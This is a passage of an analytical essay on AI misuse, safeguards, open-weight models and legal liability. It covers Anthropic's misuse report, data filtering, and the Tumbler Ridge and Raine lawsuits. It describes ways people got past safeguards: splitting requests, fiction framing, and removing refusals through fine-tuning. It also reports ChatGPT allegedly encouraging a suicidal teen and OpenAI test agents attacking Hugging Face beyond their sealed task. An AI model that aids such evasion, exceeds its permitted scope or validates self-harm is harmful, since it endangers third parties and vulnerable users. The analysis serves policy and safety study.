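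Whether this is acceptable depends on the subject. If the five requests that got through were for phishing emails, they would add little to the many that criminals already send, and annoying 10,000 customers to stop the other 95 would be hard to justify. If they were for help with a pandemic virus, five would be far too many, and the company should probably accept more false alarms. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, since an innocent biologist at least gets some answer.

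The 95% is also less reassuring than it looks, because a malicious user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Account monitoring works better when malicious customers make repeated attempts, though. Suppose each innocent customer sends 20 requests a day, each malicious one sends 10, and the company investigates only accounts with three flags in a day. If flags on innocent requests were random, the company would investigate about one innocent customer every two days instead of handling 10,000 flags a day. It would also catch nearly every malicious customer.

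Monitoring works less well than this because real flags are not random. A virologist's work might set off the classifier all day, while a criminal who has found a universal jailbreak might never set it off. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor were right that it is much easier to judge an account afterwards than a request when it arrives. An investigator can take time to read hundreds of requests together and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. However, the harm may already be done by the time the account is reviewed.

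### What Anthropic's misuse report shows

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's answers). The misuse it describes involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. In the section on hacking, Anthropic says that safeguards have greatly reduced Mythos's ability to do harm.

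Some of the evidence supports that explanation. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic ranks among its weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help.

But there are other possible reasons why Fable and Mythos hardly appear:

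- Anthropic does not offer Mythos to the general public, so few malicious users could have reached it even if it had no classifiers. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and failed. People did want the stronger models, and restricted access was part of what stopped them.
- The report calls Fable 5 a recent model, so people probably had only part of the period in which to misuse it.
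- Many of these users may not have needed anything stronger. The dating studio wanted plausible small talk, and Opus was enough for hackers to break into airlines and software companies.
- When Fable's classifiers send a request to Opus, any misuse that follows takes place on Opus. This is partly a success for the safeguard, since the user gets a weaker model, but it also moves cases from one column to another.
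- Anthropic can report only the misuse it found. People skilled enough to get past the best safeguards may also be the best at hiding.

The choice of cases probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases, and serious misuse of its strongest model would have been notable. But cases chosen this way are little help in estimating how common misuse is or what share of it the safeguards stop. Nobody outside the company can work out that share, because the report doesn't include the number of malicious attempts. Other investigators find cases too, such as CrowdStrike, which described attackers who got past commercial models' safeguards from May to August.

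The report is more useful on how safeguards fail, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to praise its safeguards and little reason to invent embarrassing failures. The company discloses that a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but its members got others through by hiding what the software was for and dividing the work among sessions. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned them, but they had already built a simulator that works without Claude.

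### Holding back a model

A company that does not trust its safeguards can withhold the model from release. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found them "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

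This should temper any optimism drawn from the September report. The company judged that classifiers that had seemed good enough for Fable 5 in the summer were not good enough for the models that came after it. Each new model can give a malicious user more help, so letting through the same five requests a day becomes more dangerous even if the classifier works as well as before.

The release pause is separate from the decision, announced in the same essay, to start training the next model six weeks late, in January. That delay is meant to give staff time to work on security and alignment, and Amodei said no particular danger had prompted it. It is also unclear how much effect the release pause has had so far. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Fable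 and Mythos.

Withholding a model from a public service prevents misuse there more dependably than any filter. But it keeps the model from legitimate users, including people who defend networks, and other developers may release something similar in the meantime. Anthropic decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough, though it has commercial reasons to decide quickly. Amodei wants a law that lets a federal body decide when companies must pause training.

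Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. xAI took nearly the opposite position when it called Grok a neutral tool. A developer that accepts Amodei's view cannot consistently say that only the user is responsible, at least for kinds of misuse that the developer could reasonably have blocked.

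### Stopping, delaying, hindering and detecting

People who disagree about whether companies can prevent misuse often mean different things by "prevent". If it means never helping a malicious user, no hosted service can promise it. Classifiers can come fairly close for a few subjects that almost nobody needs answers about, but not for emails, computer code or most biology, where the harm depends on the user's purpose, which the user doesn't have to mention.

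Companies can more often delay misuse than prevent it. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform, after its classifier had blocked a grant application for experiments to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using accounts under new identities. A delay of a few days does little to hinder a research programme that runs for years. But withholding a model that is good at hacking from the public for four months could help a great deal, if software makers use the time to repair the flaws it can find.

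Safeguards can also make misuse slower and more expensive. The bird flu researcher had to use weak models, and other users had to pay resellers or steal keys. The delay and expense can be enough to stop a man who acts on a jealous impulse. They matter less to a state, which can pay, or to criminals who charge their use to someone else's account.

Companies often detect misuse after some of the harm is done, as with the rocket builders in Yemen. Detection still lets a company close accounts, warn victims and improve its classifiers. It also affects blame, because a company that has seen banned users return within days can foresee that the next one will too, much as Tesla could foresee further misuse from McGee's strikeouts.

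Even if one company stops all misuse of its own models, the misuse may only move elsewhere. After the ban, the operator of the virologists' platform changed its software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The new code included a test that failed if a question of the kind Claude normally rejects reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

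## Preventing misuse once a model can be downloaded

After Anthropic's ban, the operator of the virologists' platform still depended on other companies, which could ban the operator too. People who download an open-weight model do not depend on a company in this way. They have the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, so they can run and alter it on their own computers.

The developer of a downloadable model cannot monitor users' accounts, filter their requests or take back copies already downloaded. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

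The main protection that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests. Safety training tends to hide a dangerous ability without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to make refusals and similar protections permanent failed within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes within a few dozen. A step is one small adjustment to the model's weights.

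People also share altered copies of models, so a malicious user doesn't need to know how to alter one. In a pilot test reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, copies modified not to refuse requests had almost no guardrails left. Some models refuse very little even before anyone alters them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

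### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In early November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The licence lets people use, alter and redistribute the model. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* mentions two conditions, both commercial: large companies that sell access to the model need an agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display its name.

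Moonshot noticed that its model became better at hacking as training went on. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security-related text and exercises in the general training material. It removed both from the training material for the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary programming. It then tested whether the filtered model and an unfiltered version could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel.

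The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The filtered one failed twice as often but still succeeded on 81.0%. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored only 33%, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. By these figures, filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next.

Outside evaluators have found little else to hold a malicious user back. Colville reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest hacking score of any open-weight model, and that the model did not refuse any of the firm's questions on safety grounds. British and American government testers had examined Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack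 on a simulated company network, though the network had no defenders and had been built with a way in.

In defence of the release, Moonshot told reporters that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This standard compares the model's hacking ability with that of other models but leaves out how easily criminals can use each one. A hosted model that is better at hacking may be less useful to a criminal if classifiers block his requests and investigators can close his account. K3.1 Pro could therefore extend what criminals can do while remaining less capable than the best hosted models.

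Kimi K3.1 Pro's size makes misuse somewhat harder. Even a compressed copy is about 1.4 terabytes, far too large for a home computer to run, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A jealous former boyfriend probably won't rent the machines to run it, but a criminal group or a government can.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If further training can uncover a hidden ability, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, some with and some without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

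The researchers first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they removed any document containing at least two of these terms, which cut about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

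The researchers then asked the models questions about subjects such as dual-use virology. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model did not see the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

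To test whether the protection would last, the researchers trained the filtered models further on the kind of text they had left out. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best protections added after training. The researchers compared filtering with one of those protections, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects.

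| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on Wikipedia articles | Held | Soon failed |
| Further training on the missing biology | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Missing knowledge supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training and knowledge in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone, but it too failed the last test, where the knowledge was in the prompt. That failure matters because AI agents can search the web, and a filtered model that finds a relevant paper can still answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is more convincing about a virologist than about a beginner, who may need the model to explain the paper.

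The experiment shows that filtering is much better than earlier methods, but not that it would stop a well-funded attacker. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, which many groups could afford. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not whether a person could do the laboratory work.

Later experiments have tried to strengthen the protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical text out of the main training data and, during the same training, repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model's medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone. The method can make a model slightly worse at other subjects, but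 this tradeoff improved as the models got larger. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false biology, which did not clearly help and often raised the model's scores on the dangerous questions.

Developers of models that work with genes and proteins already rely on filtering. For example, the training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that can infect animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that further training on the excluded viruses improved some of Evo 2's dangerous abilities, but that nobody knows how capable the model would have been without the filter. The paper also cites Rathi and Radford's encouraging finding that filtering reduced knowledge of the excluded subject more in larger language models than in smaller ones, though their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

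Filtering seems to have worked better for biology than for hacking in K3.1 Pro. One likely reason is that a model can't easily work out from other subjects how a particular virus behaves, whereas finding a flaw in a program is close to ordinary programming. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it while models keep improving at code. But Moonshot's comparison is only a partial test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which already had some skill at hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training.

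### How much time a hosted safeguard buys

A safeguard on a hosted model protects the public from a dangerous ability only until people can download another model with the same ability. How long that takes depends on the lag between open and closed models, which several groups have estimated. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of ability and also tracks hacking ability. UK AISI, a British government institute, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved.

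| Source and date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private tests may be the better guide. The lag could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates that it could reach nine months because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and American companies are making it harder to train on their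 models' answers.

Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking ability in January, and its classifiers block every criminal who tries to use it. If downloadable models are six months behind hosted ones, criminals could download a model with the same ability in July, so even perfect classifiers would have delayed their access by only six months.

Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot. Colville lends this some support, reporting that Mythos 5 scored only three percentage points above K3.1 Pro on an important hacking test. But UK AISI wrote that defenders have "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). A six-month delay is long enough to repair a known flaw in a web browser, but probably not to replace a hospital's old computers or prepare vaccines against an engineered virus. Delay is therefore more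 useful against hacking than against biological weapons, where developers have the most reason to want lasting protection.

An open model can also be dangerous even when better hosted models exist. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users received the fixes.

### The case for publishing weights

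Open models have considerable benefits. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study what filtering does inside them, which outsiders cannot do with a model they reach only through a company's website. Organisations can adapt an open model to their own work and keep their data on their own systems. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, including organisations that the makers of the best hosted models have not selected for access, to check software that nobody has reviewed in years.

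Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a company with too few chips to serve every user can still gain influence by publishing its model's weights, because others can run the model. Customers who run it themselves also don't depend on a provider that could raise its prices or cut them off.

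*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the data filtering used to remove virology can also remove historical events or political views. Users could train an ordinary open model on the missing history, but if developers make filtering very hard to undo, censorship will be hard to undo too. This is a good reason for developers to publish what they filter out, at least by subject, but it doesn't justify leaving in instructions for weapons.

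None of these benefits requires publishing every model. In *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim argued in December 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had acted very irresponsibly if, as its published documents suggested, it had released a new model without safety tests. He thought the model was probably not dangerous, but that a developer has to find this out before publication because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. Researchers have since reported hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

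Some developers have begun to accept such a duty. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent weakened the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before release, and that before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.AI reviewed the model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The Chinese government may have influenced these decisions, since it proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

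### The trainer, the modifier and the user

Suppose the man who wants to read his former girlfriend's messages gives up on hosted chatbots. A company has trained a model and published its weights, and a hobbyist has altered a copy so that it no longer refuses anything and posted it online. The man downloads that copy and has it write the spying program.

The man is the human director because he chose the goal and the victim, and the other two's involvement does not reduce his blame. The hobbyist had never heard of the woman and may only have wanted help with violent crime novels, but anyone who offers the public a model without refusals can foresee that some people will use it to hurt others. If the hobbyist advertised the model for spying on partners, he would be close to an accomplice. A researcher who alters a private copy to test its safeguards does nothing wrong.

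The company looks more like a traditional toolmaker than xAI does, since it gave up control of the model when it published the weights. But it controlled the decision to publish, just as Sparrow's commander controls whether the aircraft takes off. It could also have foreseen the hobbyist's changes, because researchers have shown repeatedly that people can remove a model's refusals. A reasonable developer would therefore test a version without refusals before publication and decide whether to publish based on what that version can do. It should also leave a larger margin for error than a hosted service, which can correct its mistakes.

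Developers can answer that someone else would have published a similar model anyway. Moonshot's own results give this some support, since DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the hacking test, compared with 81.0% for K3.1 Pro. Unlike a man who wants to do harm, a developer who doesn't can reasonably ask how much its release adds to what criminals can already do. But every developer can point to the one before it. If all of them may publish whatever is slightly worse than the best available model, the abilities open to criminals will keep growing and no developer will be responsible for the increase.

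People sometimes remove a model's safeguards without knowing it. A dental practice that trained an open model on its own appointment records might weaken them, since even training on Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. The developer is much more likely than a dentist to know about this problem, so it should warn customers and tell them how to test the model again. A practice that ignored the warning would bear some of the responsibility.

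Many people lack the machines to run large open models, so they will use them through companies that host them. Those companies can monitor accounts and filter requests, as Anthropic does, so they share responsibility for misuse they could have stopped. Moonshot's licence already requires the larger hosts to sign an agreement with it, and Moonshot could make monitoring for misuse a condition of that agreement.

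## The British Columbia school shooting: what a company owes when it has seen warning signs

A company that hosts a model can learn things about its users that the publisher of an open-weight model never will. In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

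American prosecutors accuse another person, who is awaiting trial, of conspiring with Van Rootselaar, according to HeadTopics' *Lawyers Seek Release for James Bryant Tumbler Ridge Shooting Co-Conspirator* (2026). Nobody disputes that Van Rootselaar was to blame for the killings. The lawsuits are about what OpenAI should have done with what it knew.

### What OpenAI saw and did

OpenAI says it found the account while looking for abuse and identified it for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police published her name.

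OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The provincial government says its officials met with the company the day after the attack, at a previously scheduled meeting, and that the company did not mention the account. A day later, OpenAI asked the province how to reach the RCMP, according to Seek Your Sounds.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and changed how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. It also agreed to work more closely with Canadian police and health agencies, according to Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws*. But when OpenAI described its policy in April, it still promised to notify police only of an "imminent and credible" risk.

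The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the RCMP, but that executives overruled them out of concern for the company's image. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part. It is also unclear how many employees wanted to call the police. One victim's mother said 12, while a later account of the lawsuits mentions two.

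The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, the federal judge hearing the cases in California, refused OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed. Versions of the complaints with few redactions are due by 8 December, and the two sides must then agree on what to black out in the full logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her order did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

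### British Columbia's suit and OpenAI's answer

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. They allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. They want OpenAI to pay for a new school and to make ChatGPT safer. They also allege that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack.

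Survivors and victims' families have sued separately. They chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 and often gives the parents of a murdered child nothing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026).

On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

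- OpenAI had no duty to alert the police, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
- The US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service, so the law on defective products does not apply to it.
- None of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and Van Rootselaar's use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025.

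OpenAI also wants Canadian courts to hear the cases, and Corley is due to consider that request on 17 December. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that most of the evidence and witnesses bearing on the cause of the attack are in British Columbia, including police officers, school officials and mental-health workers. The argument suits OpenAI, but it is also reasonable, because nobody can say whether a call to the RCMP would have prevented the attack without knowing how the force would have responded.

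The argument that ChatGPT is not a product fits badly with the view that it is a tool. Anyone who calls it a tool has little reason to object when courts ask whether it was defective, as the jury in Miami did with Autopilot. In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued both that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Defendants may make arguments that are hard to reconcile, but the public need not accept both.

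### Why the killer's guilt does not settle the matter

Suppose a hotel guest leaves a notebook in the lobby, and the night manager reads in it a plan to set fire to a wedding on Saturday. The manager bans the guest from the hotel but tells no one about the plan. If the guest burns down the wedding hall, he is a murderer, and the manager's silence does not make the guest less guilty. But the manager is also to blame for ignoring what he knew when he could easily have phoned in a warning.

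Two people can each be fully to blame for their own conduct. The Miami jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they determined who would pay, but blame does not have to be divided that way. So OpenAI cannot clear itself by blaming Van Rootselaar. It needs to show that it did not know enough to act, that it had no useful way to act, or that its decision was reasonable at the time.

OpenAI could have acted during the eight months it had. The province says the company also had a name, email addresses and rough locations for both accounts. Its privacy policy allowed it to share such information with authorities to protect the public but did not require it to, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

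It is harder to establish what the company knew. The ban shows that the conversations alarmed somebody, but banning an innocent novelist harms her much less than sending the police to her door, so a company can sensibly ban people it would not report. People who know about the shooting will also find the logs more ominous than they would have in June 2025. If the plaintiffs can prove that trained investigators read the logs at the time and urged the company to call the police, their case can't be dismissed as hindsight.

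In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI had already examined the shooter's account.

### The therapist and the telephone company

Even if the night manager behaved badly, the victims might not be able to sue him. American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. They make exceptions for special relationships, most famously the one between therapist and patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two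 months later Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Telephone companies, by contrast, do not hear the criminals who plan murders by phone, and US law largely forbids them to listen. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their services. The Court compared them to phone and internet companies, which are generally not culpable just for serving the public.

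| | How it learns of a threat | What it knows about the person | Duty to warn in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | It usually doesn't | Name, address and records of calls | None |
| Therapist | The patient says so | What the patient has said in treatment, plus a professional assessment | Yes, if the patient seriously threatens an identifiable person |
| OpenAI | Software flags the account and staff review it | What the user has typed, without a professional assessment | Undecided |

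OpenAI resembles a phone company whose staff have already listened to the call. ChatGPT also answers its users, whereas a phone line only carries their words to somebody else. Corley weakened the comparison slightly when she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). (That act lets companies reveal messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it would not necessarily have stopped OpenAI from calling the police.)

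The comparison with therapists has problems too. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and can ask them what they meant, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction, lie or test the system. Even a therapist might not have had a duty here. In 1980 the California Supreme Court declined to hold a county liable for releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood and then did so. He had not named a child, and the court thought general warnings would do little good. OpenAI's point that nobody mentioned the school is therefore a serious legal argument.

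It is weaker as a moral argument. Police can visit a named suspect even when there is no named victim to warn. The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold is also hard to defend. California's rule for therapists does not require a threat to be imminent, and police have more time to prevent an attack that is months away.

### What a duty to report would cost

OpenAI says it avoids reporting users too readily, partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. As with classifiers, most alarms would be false, because few people who write about violence commit any. Suppose a company's reviewers examine 10,000 alarming accounts a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. If the reviewers report eight of those ten and 5% of the others, the police will receive a little over 500 reports, and all but eight will concern people who would not have attacked anyone.

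Several hundred unpleasant visits would be justified if they prevented eight school shootings. They would be harder to justify if they prevented only one assault, or if armed officers frightened people who were already desperate. The police might also find that a suspect had broken no law and do nothing.

A law that makes companies search for dangerous users also raises concerns about surveillance. People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and the searches could easily expand to cover drug use or illegal immigration. Other governments could copy the law and treat dissidents as dangerous. Users have an interest in privacy even if OpenAI isn't the most convincing advocate for it. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that the company had broken privacy laws when it collected data to train its models.

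Reporting users to the police may deter people who need help from asking for it. Someone with violent thoughts may never mention them to a chatbot that might call the police, and so may never hear advice to see a doctor. Some evidence comes from a 2014 study of therapists' duties to warn about dangerous patients. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that adopted these duties at different times, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. His explanation is that patients avoid treatment or therapists avoid dangerous patients. A comparison of states can't rule out other causes, and talking to ChatGPT is not treatment, but the result is a good reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

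These concerns are a much stronger argument against a duty to search everyone's conversations than against a duty to report what trained reviewers have already read and judged a credible threat. Similarly, US law requires online services to report sexual images of children when they learn of them, but not to search for them. A company could escape such a duty by not looking, but lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring large services to review the most serious flags and publish how many they report.

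British Columbia's attorney general has asked the Canadian government for clear reporting thresholds that apply to all AI companies. Bond reported that Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also wants the law to require reports, because only people who profit from the technology now check the companies' safety systems. A narrow duty to report seems justified, but it would have covered Tumbler Ridge only if the plaintiffs are right about what the reviewers concluded.

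### Raine v. OpenAI

In another lawsuit, the person harmed was the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him to end his life.

OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed it at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

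"Misuse" here means breaking the company's rules, whereas hackers intend to harm somebody else. A user's breach of the rules does little to show that the company took enough care. OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm because it could foresee that some users would try it, and a boy in a suicidal crisis is among the people least able to follow terms of service. Tesla could at least point to a driver who understood his duty and was fit to perform it. The 100 referrals are a better defence for OpenAI because they concern what ChatGPT did, but they also suggest that ChatGPT continued the conversation despite strong evidence of danger.

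Warning someone is easier in such a case because the company can tell a parent instead of the police. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Privacy still matters, since some teenagers have good reason to fear their parents, but a mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

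The Raines' case had apparently not reached a verdict by early December 2026, when families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, product-liability claims over GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, are being coordinated, and OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app in February.

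### The states' consumer suits

Ten US states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for its users. Florida was the first, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that these eight states used the same outside lawyers and that their suits share long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. They want fines and an end to misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for different ages.

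Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2 billion, which cites both Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). (California's suit, filed a day earlier, concerns an attack by OpenAI's own agents.)

Under consumer law, a state that accuses a company of misleading the public has a simpler case than the families, because it does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It therefore matters less whether the user, a killer or a suicidal boy, made the final decision. But a company can comply with a ban on misleading claims by describing its product more honestly, without having to call the police about the next dangerous user.

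## The Hugging Face attack: harm that no person ordered

In most of the cases so far, a user outside the company that built the AI system played some part in the harm. No outsider was involved in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told the agents to attack practice programs in a sealed test, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

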